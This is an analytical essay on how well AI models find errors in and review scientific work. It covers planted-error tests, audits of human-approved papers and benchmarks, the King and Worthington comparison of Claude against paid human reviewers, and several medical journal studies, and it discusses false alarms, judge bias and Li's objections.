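There is no sign that any of the 15 models did anything so crude. But models differ in how much they write, and McAleese and colleagues found that critics of code who made more claims caught more bugs. Longer lists of claims could explain some of the gap between 53% and 96%. Geekweek Interia and Gomenyuk both report detection rates but not false alarms, so we can't tell from their numbers how much of the gap they explain.

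False alarms matter more in ordinary use than in the test, because most manuscripts don't have any particular fault. Let b be the share of manuscripts that have the fault, h the chance that a critic reports it when it is there, and f the chance that the critic reports it when it isn't. Then

share of reports that are right = bh / (bh + (1 − b)f)

Suppose that 5% of trials have biased randomisation and that a journal receives 2,000 manuscripts, of which 100 have the fault and 1,900 do not. The detection rates below are those of Opus 5.5 and the BMJ reviewers, and the false-alarm rates are invented:

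| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Faulty papers caught | Sound papers accused | Reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 1% | 96 | 19 | 83% |
| 96% | 10% | 96 | 190 | 34% |
| 96% | 30% | 96 | 570 | 14% |
| 27% | 1% | 27 | 19 | 59% |

The critics in the first and third rows would look the same in a test where every manuscript has the fault, but an editor would be delighted with the first and might soon stop listening to the third. Choosing between the critics in the second and last rows is harder. The one in the second row accuses ten times as many sound papers, but it also catches more than three times as many faulty ones. It may well be the better critic if an editor can check an accusation in two minutes, but it may not be if checking means writing to the trial's statisticians and waiting for an answer.

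Researchers could measure false alarms by giving each critic some manuscripts without planted errors. But published trials have faults of their own, so a complaint about an unaltered paper may be correct. To get around this, researchers can give the critic the original paper, with the random list, and the altered copy, with the odd and even dates, in separate sessions and compare how often it objects to the allocation in each. They need to be confident that the original allocation was sound, but they don't need a full list of the paper's real faults.

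The paired test would still not measure precision for the whole review. Measuring that requires someone to check every criticism, including those unrelated to the planted errors.

The score also doesn't measure whether a critic can judge what is important. Researchers can report major and minor errors separately, as Schroter and colleagues did, but a review that opens with the biased randomisation still gets the same score as one that mentions it in point 27, after a minor complaint about formatting. An editor with ten minutes might act on the first review and miss the error in the second.

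The choice of errors also limits what the result shows. People plant faults that they can describe and that fit into an existing manuscript. Most of these are faults that already have names, and textbooks explain how to look for them. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* recommends a mnemonic, RAMbo, whose first letter is a reminder to ask whether the allocation was random, whether it was concealed and whether the groups were similar at the start. A model trained on the textbooks, which can work through such questions without tiring, ought to do well. The test provides much less evidence about how well a model would find faults that nobody has described before, because nobody would have thought to plant them.

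### Error-spotting and ordinary peer review

Li (2026) agrees in *Is AI review better than human review?* that AI is good at spotting errors, but objects that the set-up of Brian and colleagues "has little in common with typical paper review in life sciences". Li, a bioinformatician, does not elaborate on the difference. Li's wider case against AI review concerns journals that make authors answer every comment.

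A high score on planted errors is only weak evidence that a model can do the parts of reviewing that don't involve finding a wrong sentence. For example, a paper might report, with sound methods and correct statistics, that mice without a certain gene gain weight. A good reviewer might ask whether the mice gained weight because they moved less, whether removing the gene also disturbed a neighbouring gene, and which further experiment would distinguish between these explanations. The reviewer might also know that another laboratory has nearly finished the same work in rats.

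Finding errors is still part of a reviewer's job, and people often fail at it, even outside artificial tests. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the real reporting deficiencies in a group of randomised trials, an even lower share than in the tests with planted errors. *Keep calm and carry on* also concludes that peer review routinely misses significant errors, including at reputable journals.

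Published papers also suggest that reviewers miss problems. The CONSORT guidelines list the minimum that a report of a randomised trial should contain. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* cites an analysis of 463 abstracts from five leading medical journals, which followed the guidelines on 67% of points overall, with individual journals ranging from 55% to 78%. These omissions are less serious than errors that invalidate a trial, and abstracts are short, but a reviewer with a checklist could have caught them.

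This reply is strong for clinical trials but weaker for the papers Li has in mind. Most of the evidence that reviewers miss errors comes from randomised trials, the kind of paper that Brian and colleagues used. A model that finds nearly all of the standard faults in such trials would catch errors that reviewers miss, which would be useful provided that its false alarms are manageable. In a field without standard faults, reviewers spend most of their time on questions like those about the mice, and planted errors don't reliably show whether models or people answer those questions better.

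Gomenyuk, a medical journalist, would welcome the models as something closer to a spell-checker than a replacement for reviewers, partly because an error in an article doesn't prove that the study itself was flawed. An author may describe a proper random allocation badly. Hospital staff may also have ignored the random list while the article describes the allocation perfectly, which is more worrying because neither a person nor a model could discover it from the manuscript alone.

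## Flaws found in work that people had already approved

Planted errors are artificial, so another way to test a critic is to give it real work that people have already approved and check whether the faults it reports are genuine. Any confirmed faults are ones that the people who approved the work missed.

McAleese and colleagues had CriticGPT critique a large number of answers from ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". It wrote one critique of each answer, without the search that makes its critiques longer. CriticGPT had trained mainly on code, but most of these answers were not code. Whenever a critique named a problem, a contractor re-examined the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating.

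Some of these answers would have lost their high rating even without a critique, because the second contractor might be stricter than the first or pay more attention. In a separate replication without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers a similarly low rating 6% of the time, compared with about 24% for flagged answers reviewed with critiques.

This is useful to a company that wants to clean its training data, whatever the explanation. If the two kinds of review take equally long, a contractor who reads flagged answers finds four times as many bad ones per hour. McAleese and colleagues also found that it was better to start with the critiques their reward model scored highest, because these were more likely to point out a real problem and less likely to describe one that didn't exist.

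But the critic might still miss most of the bad answers. Suppose it flags 1,000 of 10,000 approved answers. Contractors who read only those would downgrade 240, while contractors who reread all 10,000 without help would downgrade 600, at ten times the cost. McAleese and colleagues don't report what share of the answers CriticGPT flagged, so readers can't repeat this calculation with the real numbers.

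### What the fourfold gap is made of

In this audit, CriticGPT both selected the answers that contractors looked at again and suggested faults for them to look for. Its suggestions might have helped contractors see real faults, but they might also have persuaded them of faults that were not there. The audit therefore doesn't establish that CriticGPT is four times as good as a contractor at finding faults.

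Any one of these effects could produce the whole gap. In each row of this invented table, contractors downgrade 60 of 1,000 approved answers without help and 240 of 1,000 flagged answers with a critique:

| What the critic does | Faulty answers per 1,000 approved | Faulty answers per 1,000 flagged | Sound answers downgraded per 1,000 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only picks out suspicious answers | 120 | 480 | 0 |
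| Only helps contractors see faults | 240 | 240 | 0 |
| Only misleads contractors | 60 | 60 | 180 |

A critic that only picks out suspicious answers flags faulty ones more often than chance would. Contractors notice half of the faults with or without its critiques, so they would have downgraded just as many flagged answers without reading them. A critic that only helps contractors see faults chooses answers no better than chance, but contractors notice every fault with its critiques and only a quarter without them. A critic that only misleads contractors reveals no faults they would have missed, and three quarters of the downgrades are mistakes.

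The rating changes probably reflect a mixture of real flaws and ones CriticGPT invented. Contractors didn't accept everything they read, since they left the rating more or less unchanged in 76% of the flagged cases. But invented problems could have misled some of them, and the audit had no answer key to check for this.

In their experiment with programming contest problems, the researchers did know which solutions were correct. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one of two solutions without running any code, and critiques of both solutions did not significantly improve their choices. Results on such hard problems are weak evidence about ordinary answers, but they show that contractors can read a critique of a faulty answer and be no better at recognising the fault.

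A simple addition to the audit could have separated some of these effects: having contractors also re-examine some flagged answers without seeing the critiques. Any increase over 6% would then have come from the critic's choice of answers, and the rest of the gap would have come from the text of its critiques. Separating help from persuasion is harder because someone has to establish which faults are real. One test would be to attach false critiques to answers known to be sound and count how many of those answers contractors downgrade.

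The researchers could also have had contractors check a sample of the unflagged answers in the same way. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) includes such a check for benchmarks, the standard sets of questions on which developers test models. It flags suspicious questions using a statistical method from exam design instead of written critiques. The answer key was wrong or debatable for 81% of the flagged questions and 3% of the unflagged ones.

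The figure for unflagged questions lets us estimate recall. If the method flagged 100 of 1,000 questions (an invented share), it would catch 81 bad ones and miss 27, which is 3% of the other 900. It would therefore find 81 of the 108 bad questions, or 75%. The "flawless" audit has no such figure, so we can't tell whether the critic found nearly all the bad answers or only a tenth of them.

### Errors in published papers

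Researchers have since used the same approach on work that experts, rather than contractors, had approved. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-5 check 2,500 papers from two leading AI conferences and a journal. One copy of the model listed mistakes, and a second copy removed those it classified as false alarms. The researchers instructed both copies to report only objective mistakes, such as a wrong formula or a table that contradicts the text, and to ignore matters of taste.

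The checker flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of the papers. The study's own authors then examined all 316 flags in 60 papers and confirmed 263 of them, a precision of 83%. They considered 86 of the confirmed mistakes substantive, meaning they could change a result or mislead a typical reader. Most of the others were minor. For instance, one paper's text gave the length of a procedure as 500 steps, while a table gave it as 1,000.

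The people who confirmed these mistakes had built the checker and could read its explanations, so they might have been too generous. But in mathematics it is often possible to confirm a fault in a way that doesn't depend on anyone's impression. One paper claimed to prove that its method always gives two different networks of points different descriptions. The method starts with a number at each point, computes a new number for each, and then pools the old and new numbers without recording which is which. A reviewer found two networks that refute the theorem:

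| | Old numbers | New numbers | Pooled description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0, 2 | 1, 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| Network 2 | 1, 3 | 0, 2 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |

The two networks are different but have the same description, so the theorem is false, however persuasive or unpersuasive the checker's comment was.

The checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, which Bianchi and colleagues report as the number of mistakes the papers contain. If 83% of flags are correct across all the papers, the checker found about 3.9 real mistakes per paper. It caught 60% of the 90 errors that the researchers planted in copies of their own papers. If it catches natural mistakes at the same rate, the average paper has about 6.5. Both assumptions are shaky, partly because the researchers measured the 83% precision only on papers with at least one flag for a substantive mistake, which were about 27% of the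 total. The checker may be less accurate on the rest.

Many of the false alarms came from the way the checker read the papers. In one case, the software that converted the page to text dropped a square root sign, and the checker objected to the resulting formula. In another, the checker rejected a correct definition because the paper used the letter Z for what other papers usually call p. A person familiar with the paper could quickly dismiss either objection.

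The wording of the request also matters when a model reviews approved work. In *AI finds errors in 90% of Wikipedia's best articles*, Bayer (2025) asked ChatGPT every day for a month to "find at least one error" in Wikipedia's featured article of the day. Editors review featured articles for accuracy, and only about 0.1% of all Wikipedia articles qualify. Bayer, who has edited Wikipedia since 2003, looked up the sources for each claim and confirmed at least one error in 28 of the 31 articles. One article gave a skyscraper 70 floors instead of 67, apparently because of vandalism that had gone unnoticed for five years.

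The request assumes there is an error, so it encourages a model to produce one. ChatGPT reported 56 errors, and Bayer confirmed 38 of them, or 68%. The 90% in the title is higher because ChatGPT often made more than one claim about an article. If two independent claims each have a 68% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.32², or about 90%.

Headlines about AI audits often count flagged errors that nobody has confirmed. In November 2026, a widely shared post on X reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. The post mentioned an audit of 50,000 papers, but *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) points out that most of them got only a shallow check for problems such as plagiarism. The 872 errors came from 659 papers. Durrett, a computer scientist, asked the astrophysicist Paul Torrey to look at some of the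 claims about papers Torrey knew.

The top item on the list concerned a paper's claim that its galaxy simulations matched observations. Torrey thought the wording was perhaps generous, but supported by evidence and not an error. Claude's correction relied too heavily on one way of calibrating the observations, which specialists generally avoid. Torrey checked only a few claims, so this doesn't show what share of the 872 are wrong. But the person who confirms a flag may need to be a specialist, because a reader who didn't know about the calibration could easily have accepted Claude's version.

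### Answer keys and proofs

The largest gap between what experts found alone and what they found with AI is in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem before release. Other reviewers then rechecked a random sample and found errors in about 1 in 20 (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024, *FrontierMath*). Epoch AI later knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems, and assumed 10% to be on the safe side (*Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*).

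In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed that most of the flags were valid and promised a thorough human review. A month later it released *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, whose changelog lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, a total of 147 of the original 350 (42%).

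Experts found 5% of the problems faulty without AI and 42% with it, a gap that probably reflects, in part, different definitions of an error. According to the reference site systems-analysis.ru, the human second review covered only 35 problems and found two wrong answers, or about 1 in 20. It also found six problems with missing assumptions, which bring the share with faults to as much as 23%. Epoch's reviewers may also have found some of the 147 errors themselves, so it is not confirmed that AI flagged all of them.

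Even so, the original review clearly missed a great deal. The best models of 2024 could not have helped much, because they solved fewer than 2% of the problems, and it is hard to check the answer to a problem one can't solve.

*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* concerns theorems from one of the most selective journals in mathematics. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), mathematicians translated 50 theorems into a formal language that a computer can check, and reviewed the translations. They then ran three AI audits on each and checked the findings by hand:

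| Result of the audit | Number of theorems |
|---|---|
| No significant problem found | 32 |
| Mistake in the translation | 11 |
| Assumption missing from the published paper | 7 |

The seven published theorems were false as stated because they lacked assumptions, but most of those assumptions were trivial. A theorem might need to exclude zero, for instance, which every specialist would know without being told. Saying that the journal published seven false theorems would therefore be literally true but misleading. The lack of reported problems in 32 theorems is also informative, because other people have worked with the statements since their release and nobody has found another faulty translation.

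A critic that flags fewer errors can be more reliable about the ones it does flag. *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen published mathematics papers. The AI flagged only five, and Castillo-Ramirez, a mathematician, confirmed a mistake in each. One was in Castillo-Ramirez's own 2023 paper, in a calculation the author had already doubted. Five papers are too few to establish a precision of 100%, and the unflagged papers may contain mistakes that the AI missed.

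### The advantage of going second

These audits are good evidence that human approval does not guarantee quality. They cover work approved by paid raters, conference reviewers and professional mathematicians, and many of the flaws were confirmed in ways that don't depend on trusting the model.

Flaws that models find in approved work are weak evidence that models are better critics than people, because people always review the work first. Suppose that some papers contain 100 flaws, and that a person and a model each find half of the flaws in whatever they review. The person finds 50, the authors fix them, and the model then finds 25 of the remaining 50. If the model had gone first, the person would have found 25 flaws that the model had missed.

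Later checks also find errors in work that AI has approved. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes an AI-assisted draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 55 years. Several leading models checked the draft over twelve rounds and found no error. OSVerify, an AI system for refereeing mathematics, then found one and suggested a repair. OSVerify also found a significant mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints that had passed the company's internal review. Experts confirmed the mistakes, though the main conclusions still held.

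These audits include only faults that people had already missed, which reverses the bias in CriticGPT's test on natural bugs, where a contractor had already caught every bug. The people who missed the faults also usually had a different task from the model, which only had to look for faults. A contractor rating an answer or a referee advising a journal has to judge the work as a whole.

A fair comparison would give the same approved work to a model and to a new person, ask both to look for faults, and have a specialist check their reports without knowing who wrote which. The unaided replication by McAleese and colleagues comes closest, but its contractors were rating answers rather than looking for faults, and they had no critic to flag answers for rechecking.

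## Blind comparisons of whole peer reviews

Besides finding errors, peer reviewers suggest further analyses, name earlier work that the paper omits and point out confusing passages. A blind choice between two whole reviews of the same paper can reflect all of this, but the judge may prefer a fluent review to one that finds more errors.

### Harvard's paid reviewers against Claude

The most one-sided result comes from *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026). King and Worthington work at Harvard University's Institute for Quantitative Social Science, which runs rapidPeer, a service that gives academics feedback on a draft before they submit it to a journal. Specialists choose the reviewers from other institutions. The service pays reviewers well and is likely to hire them again if they do a good job. Authors and reviewers don't learn each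 other's names. The service asks reviewers to read the whole paper and write at least one and a half to two pages of constructive comments, without worrying about whether a particular journal should publish it.

King and Worthington used all 124 eligible submissions from 2019 to 2026. Ten papers had two human reviews, so there were 134 human reviews to compare with AI ones. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey about the human reviews, 65 rated the quality of theirs high or very high. King directs the institute, and the researchers disclosed their role in creating and running rapidPeer as a conflict of interest, but rapidPeer's reviewers lost the comparison, so the result does little to promote the service.

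The AI reviewer was Claude Opus 4.8, an older model than Opus 5.5, which did best on planted errors. It reviewed each paper under two conditions. In the matched condition, it received the anonymised paper and the human reviewers' exact guidelines, and had no tools. In the tuned condition, it received a prompt written specially for it and could search the web, which it did an average of 12.4 times per review.

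The fullest account of the tuned prompt and the results is a Chinese news report, 新智元's *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026). King and Worthington wrote the prompt before any judging and never adjusted it to raise the scores. They told Claude to study the figures as well as the text, look for earlier research that the paper's authors had missed and cite nothing from memory. Claude was also to begin with the two or three most important problems and leave out pleasantries and padding.

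Even in the matched condition, the human reviewers and Claude did not have exactly the same information. The human reviewers could open supplementary files that Claude did not have, and Claude may have learned in training about research that appeared after the draft was submitted.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judged the reviews. The researchers wanted a judge from another company so that no model would evaluate reviews written by a closely related model. For each paper, GPT-5.5 first decided which of seven areas applied: theory and ideas, methods, weaknesses, framing, communication, figures and tables, and sources. It then ranked the two reviews overall and in each applicable area, and scored each review from 0 to 10.

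GPT-5.5 judged each pair of reviews twice, in opposite orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 chose it both times. Under this rule, a judge that always picked the first review would never produce a win, and one that picked at random would give the AI review a win a quarter of the time. The rule does not correct for a judge that consistently favors AI reviews for a bad reason.

### What the AI judge and the editors chose

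The tuned AI review won 132 of the 134 overall comparisons, and the human review won none. In the other two, GPT-5.5 changed its choice when the order of the reviews changed, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026). One of the paper's figures appears to show 134 wins instead. The difference is unexplained but doesn't affect any important conclusion.

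Claude won every comparison on weaknesses, methods and sources, 99% of those on figures and tables, and 92% each on theory, framing and communication. Its overall score averaged 8.7, compared with 6.0 for the human reviewers.

The gap was especially wide in two areas where scores depend on more than skill at criticism. People averaged 4.73 on sources and Claude averaged 9.55, but Claude won only 62% of these comparisons without web search, so the search tool accounts for much of the lead. People averaged 2.95 on figures and tables and Claude averaged 7.57, but many of the human reviews did not mention the figures at all. Those reviewers did not necessarily miss any faults, because a reviewer who thinks a paper's figures are clear may reasonably say nothing about them.

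The special prompt and the search tool account for only a small part of Claude's overall lead. 新智元 gives average scores of 8.1 for the matched reviews of newer papers and 8.2 for those of older papers. The prompt and tool therefore seem to have added about half a point to a lead that was already more than two points.

A win rate depends on how consistent the judge is as well as on the gap between the AI and human reviews, so a moderate gap can produce a perfect win rate. Suppose a judge gives every AI review between 8 and 9 points and every human review between 5 and 7.5. The AI review then wins every time, even if it is only slightly more useful to the authors. This could explain the win rate of almost 100% that Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, finds suspicious because researchers are usually happy with much weaker effects.

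Human judges were less unanimous but still clearly preferred Claude. Three former editors of leading journals each compared ten randomly chosen pairs, and together they picked the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements, or 87%. This is the low end of the 87 to 100% range King and Worthington give for their main comparisons. *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) adds that the editors did not know an AI had written one review in each pair, so they weren't trying to guess which one it was.

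Thirty judgements sound like more evidence than they are. The editors evidently saw the same ten pairs, because 新智元 reports that they agreed with one another 80% of the time. It also reports that one editor never chose a human review. With these facts, one can work out how the votes fell:

- Three editors can be matched up in three ways, so ten pairs of reviews give 30 chances to agree or disagree. An agreement rate of 80% means six disagreements.
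- Whenever the editors split two to one, they produce two disagreements. They must therefore have split on three of the ten pairs.
- Human reviews got four votes in total, and none got all three votes. So one human review got two votes and two others got one each.

In nine of the ten pairs, most of the editors preferred the AI review. That is a convincing win, but with only ten pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to nearly 100%.

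新智元 also finds it striking that the editors agreed with GPT-5.5 more often (87%) than with one another. This is the same result in another form. If GPT-5.5 chose the AI review in all ten pairs, an editor agreed with it exactly when that editor chose the AI review, which happened 26 times out of 30.

### Length, style and a judge that thinks like the reviewer

AI judges may favour AI reviews for reasons unrelated to quality. King and Worthington cite earlier research in which models preferred text that other models had written, and a warning that overall scores can flatter reviews that are fluent but generic. They ran a long series of checks on the result, including these:

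| Possible explanation | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude won by writing more | Keep only the 44 pairs of similar length | Claude won all 44 |
| GPT-5.5 likes the way AI writes | Have Claude rewrite all 134 human reviews in its own style, with the same arguments | No human review won, and their average score went from 5.93 to 5.87 |
| Some of the human reviewers were weak | Take the top-rated 40% of human reviews and keep the 28 that came closest to the AI's | No human review won, and the best was still 0.7 points behind |
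| Claude knew the published versions of the papers | Compare matched reviews of papers from 2022 or earlier with those from 2025 and 2026 | Average scores of 8.2 and 8.1 |
| The result depends on one pair of models | Let Claude and GPT swap the roles of reviewer and judge, in 416 comparisons | AI reviews won over 90% with either judge |

The style check makes a mere preference for AI prose an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't fully rule it out, because Claude did the rewriting. If Claude weakened a subtle argument while improving the prose, the two effects could have cancelled out. A specialist could settle this by comparing a sample of the rewritten reviews with the originals.

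Li raises a harder objection, that AI models think alike, and cites a 2026 critique of AI judges by Baumann and colleagues. If so, a judge could prefer Claude's review because it makes the kinds of points the judge would make. Rewriting the human reviews doesn't fix this, because their arguments stay the same, and neither does swapping Claude and GPT if the two models have the same preferences.

Such a taste could lead judges to prefer the less valuable review. In an invented example, a paper uses a national survey to argue that loneliness rose sharply after 2015. One review asks for a correction for multiple tests, a clearer graph and a discussion of six more papers. The other is shorter and points out that the survey changed the wording of its question in 2015, so the rise may not be real. A specialist who remembers the change would know that the shorter review is more valuable. A judge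 who doesn't know about it might easily prefer the longer one, which is well organised and covers more ground.

In the main comparison, GPT-5.5 read only the reviews. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that King and Worthington later gave it the full manuscript too, and it still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of 134 pairs. This makes it less likely that Claude was winning with generic advice that had little to do with the paper. Having the manuscript would not help the judge in the loneliness example, since the paper's authors would presumably have dealt with the change in wording if they had known about it.

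The editors are the best check on any taste that AI models share, because they are human, but they had not read the manuscripts. Li argues that people can't judge a review's scientific depth unless they have read the paper as closely as its authors or reviewers. Erz passes on a related complaint from other readers, that the editors were apparently not specialists in the papers' subjects. The only judge that had read the papers is an AI model, which may share Claude's taste.

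Readers of the study's appendix also told Erz's side of the debate that a model had drawn up the areas of comparison and that nobody had checked them against a list made by people. A list with separate areas for figures and for sources suits a reviewer who comments on everything. The same readers found that almost all the papers were quantitative, though King and Worthington describe a wider range that includes purely qualitative work. Erz, who has used models to review drafts for several years, nevertheless credits the pair with thorough checks and accepts their claim that models are excellent reviewers.

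### False statements about the papers

A persuasive review can still be wrong about what the paper contains. To check for such errors, King and Worthington split the human reviews and Claude's matched reviews into claims. A model then compared each claim with the manuscript, without being told where the claim came from, and marked it wrong only if the manuscript contradicted it. For example, one reviewer complained that a paper had no robustness checks, although its fifth section described them.

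| | Human reviews | Claude's matched reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Claim checks | 956 | 1,039 |
| Claims marked wrong | 152 (15.9%) | 57 (5.5%) |
| Reviews with at least one wrong claim | 64.2% | 37.1% |

Claude's error rate was therefore about a third of the human rate. The checking model seems to have been reliable. People rechecked 90 of its verdicts and agreed with 87, and the other three wrongly marked a claim by Claude as false. The researchers also mixed in 258 statements that they had made false by changing a few words. The model marked all of these as false and accepted 258 true ones.

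This is better evidence than the win rates, because a claim that contradicts the manuscript is wrong whatever the judge prefers. It also goes against OpenAI's 2024 experiments with code, where the models invented more problems than the contractors did. The two studies measured this differently, but inventing problems no longer looks like a weakness unique to models.

The error rate differs from one minus precision because claims that the manuscript could not settle stayed in the total but did not count as wrong, which rewards vagueness. Suppose two reviewers make ten claims each. All ten of the first reviewer's claims can be checked, and two are wrong, so the error rate is 20%. Only five of the second reviewer's claims can be checked, and one is wrong, so the rate is 10%, even though both reviewers are wrong on a fifth of their checkable claims. But this effect could explain the whole gap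 between the human reviews and Claude's only if the share of checkable claims were nearly three times as high in the human reviews, which seems unlikely.

The claim check also covered only the matched reviews, while the headline win rates come from the tuned ones. For the tuned reviews, the researchers looked up all 651 cited works that had a standard identifier, and all of them existed. In a sample of 100 citations whose use they could assess, 99 were relevant to the point Claude was making.

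### Results from medical journals

Studies at medical journals have used ordinary reviewers instead of well-paid ones, and their results are more mixed.

*AI as a peer reviewer* (Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model reviews of 40 manuscripts from a cardiology journal, which had accepted half of them and rejected the other half. The study used the 77 original human reviews and 41 new ones generated with Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, all of which could search for sources. Two investigators edited every review into the same format, removing numbered lists and other signs of AI writing. Two experienced editors who did not know where each review came from then scored the reviews from 0 to 2 on each of seven criteria.

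| Criterion | AI reviews | Human reviews | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the manuscript | 1.88 | 1.69 | 0.031 |
| Focus | 1.93 | 1.68 | 0.002 |
| Balance | 1.88 | 1.42 | below 0.001 |
| Suggestions | 1.93 | 1.69 | 0.007 |
| Specificity and accuracy | 1.90 | 1.44 | below 0.001 |
| Politeness | 1.76 | 1.66 | 0.30 |
| Clear recommendation | 1.93 | 1.78 | 0.043 |
| Total out of 14 | 13.20 | 11.35 | below 0.001 |

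The paper counts five of the seven criteria as wins for AI, although a sixth, understanding of the manuscript, also meets its threshold of 0.05. The scale was too coarse to tell a good AI review from an excellent one. An average of 1.93 means 38 of the 41 AI reviews got full marks and the other three got 1. As the researchers admit, the editors might still have recognised AI reviews after the reformatting, and nobody measured how far the two editors agreed.

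Zancanaro and colleagues were more interested in whether each reviewer's recommendation matched the journal's decision. AI reviews matched it for 27 of 40 papers (67.5%). The human reviewers' majority recommendation matched it for 23 of the 32 papers on which they were not tied (71.9%). This difference could easily be due to chance.

This comparison favored the human reviewers, because the journal's editors read their reviews before deciding. A persuasive but mistaken reviewer could have changed the decision and then been counted as right. The AI reviews couldn't influence the decisions and still did about as well. However, all the rejected papers have since been published, so a rejection doesn't prove that a paper had a serious fault.

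An AI reviewer and a human reviewer agreed on whether to publish a paper in 87% of comparisons, while two human reviewers agreed in 80%. Zancanaro and colleagues take this as a sign that AI reviews are more consistent. They may be right, since a consistent reviewer agrees with an inconsistent one more often than two inconsistent reviewers agree with each other. But the human figure comes from only 40 comparisons, so the seven-point gap could easily be due to chance.

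Early results from a larger BMJ study also favour the models. *Quality and Comprehensiveness of Peer Reviews of Journal Submissions*, by Alahdab, Franco and colleagues, reports on 35 reviews of five papers. Five models reviewed each paper using a single prompt, and each paper also had two human reviews. An experienced editor scored every review from 1 to 5 on eight questions. For identifying strengths and weaknesses, the models averaged 4.12 and people 2.70. For constructiveness, the averages were 4.00 and 3.00. The largest gap was in comments on writing, organisation, tables and figures, where the models averaged 3.72 and people 1.80.

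These figures are very preliminary because they come from one rater and five papers. The researchers plan to cover 200 submissions to four journals, add a second editor and ask the authors for their opinions. The early result is still useful because the models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, were much weaker than Opus 4.8.

Rajakumar, Sankaran and Ashok reached the opposite conclusion in the *Postgraduate Medical Journal* in 2026. They compared ChatGPT's reviews of 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, a general medical journal, with the human reviewers' reports. The human reviewers raised more detailed and more varied substantive points. The researchers concluded that AI can screen papers for basic errors but lacks insight, critical judgement and awareness of context.

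### Why the studies disagree

Differences between the models may explain part of the disagreement. The name "ChatGPT" has covered products of very different ability since 2022, and Opus 4.8 at its highest reasoning setting is a strong model. But the age of the model can't explain all of the disagreement, since the BMJ's editor preferred even the models of 2024 and early 2025 to human reviewers on several questions.

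Prompts probably matter less than one might expect, at least for strong models. In King and Worthington's study, Claude already had most of its lead when it worked from guidelines written for people. Weaker models may need more help from the prompt, as Alharbi's did with planted errors.

The judges' criteria seem a more promising explanation. Rajakumar and colleagues looked at how detailed and varied the points were. The editors in the cardiology and BMJ studies scored qualities that favour models, such as balance and constructiveness. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) reports that AI reviewers attach a recommendation to almost every weakness they mention, while people do this less consistently. A review that suggests a fix for each complaint will score well for constructiveness, even if the complaints are ordinary.

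The same paper reports that AI reviews cover more of human reviewers' concerns than a single human reviewer does, but that this lead largely disappears when the reviews are equally long. King and Worthington's AI reviews, by contrast, won all 44 comparisons with human reviews of similar length. The two results are compatible because a judge can prefer a review for reasons other than how many human concerns it covers.

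Results also depend on which human review is used for comparison, since the best of several reviews is harder to match than a single reviewer's. When Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) compared AI reviews with the best-rated human review of each paper, GPT-5.2's review matched or beat it on 48.6% of papers.

None of this fully explains the disagreement, because the studies differ in several ways at once. For example, King and Worthington's AI judge also ranked Claude first on methods and weaknesses, where a constructive tone should matter less. A direct test would have Opus 4.8 and an older ChatGPT model review the same 119 BMJ Open articles with the same prompt, and compare both with the human reports as Rajakumar and colleagues did. If Opus 4.8 still did worse than the human reviewers, the method of comparison would be the likely cause of the disagreement.

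### Li's case against AI review

Li's main concern is the effect on authors. Journals generally require authors to answer every reviewer comment, so each extra comment takes them time, whether or not it is any good. Li once saw AI produce more than 30 bullet points on a paper that Li was also reviewing, and says answering them one by one would be painful for authors. A human reviewer might raise four points, including the most important one.

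Li searched for evidence with Claude and Gemini and found about 20 papers on AI reviews. Many of them used AI judges, and only a handful asked authors or reviewers for their opinions. None tested how AI reviews affect an ordinary review cycle in which authors must reply. Li concludes that expert review free of AI influence is essential to scientific publishing, and that editors should be able to discard a review if they strongly suspect that AI wrote all of it.

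One could reply that authors are biased too, because they prefer reviews that ask for less work. Li accepts that this preference could distort their ratings, but thinks a long review that misses the central scientific issues is far worse.

Li is right that the evidence has this gap. King and Worthington did not measure whether authors' papers improved after revision or whether AI reviews would lead editors to better decisions, and they don't claim to have done so. Li objects less to AI reviews as optional second opinions, which is close to what rapidPeer provides. Turner similarly accepts the result as evidence that AI reviews can help authors improve a paper, but wants an accountable editor, with human reviewers the editor trusts, to decide what to publish.

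These arguments don't fully support the conclusion that human review must be free of AI. Much of the burden comes from the rule that authors must answer every point. A journal could ask an AI reviewer for its five most important points, or let the editor delete trivial ones before the authors see them. Li also suggests that journals might use AI to give reviewers automatic feedback on their reports, which would be a mild influence of AI on human review.

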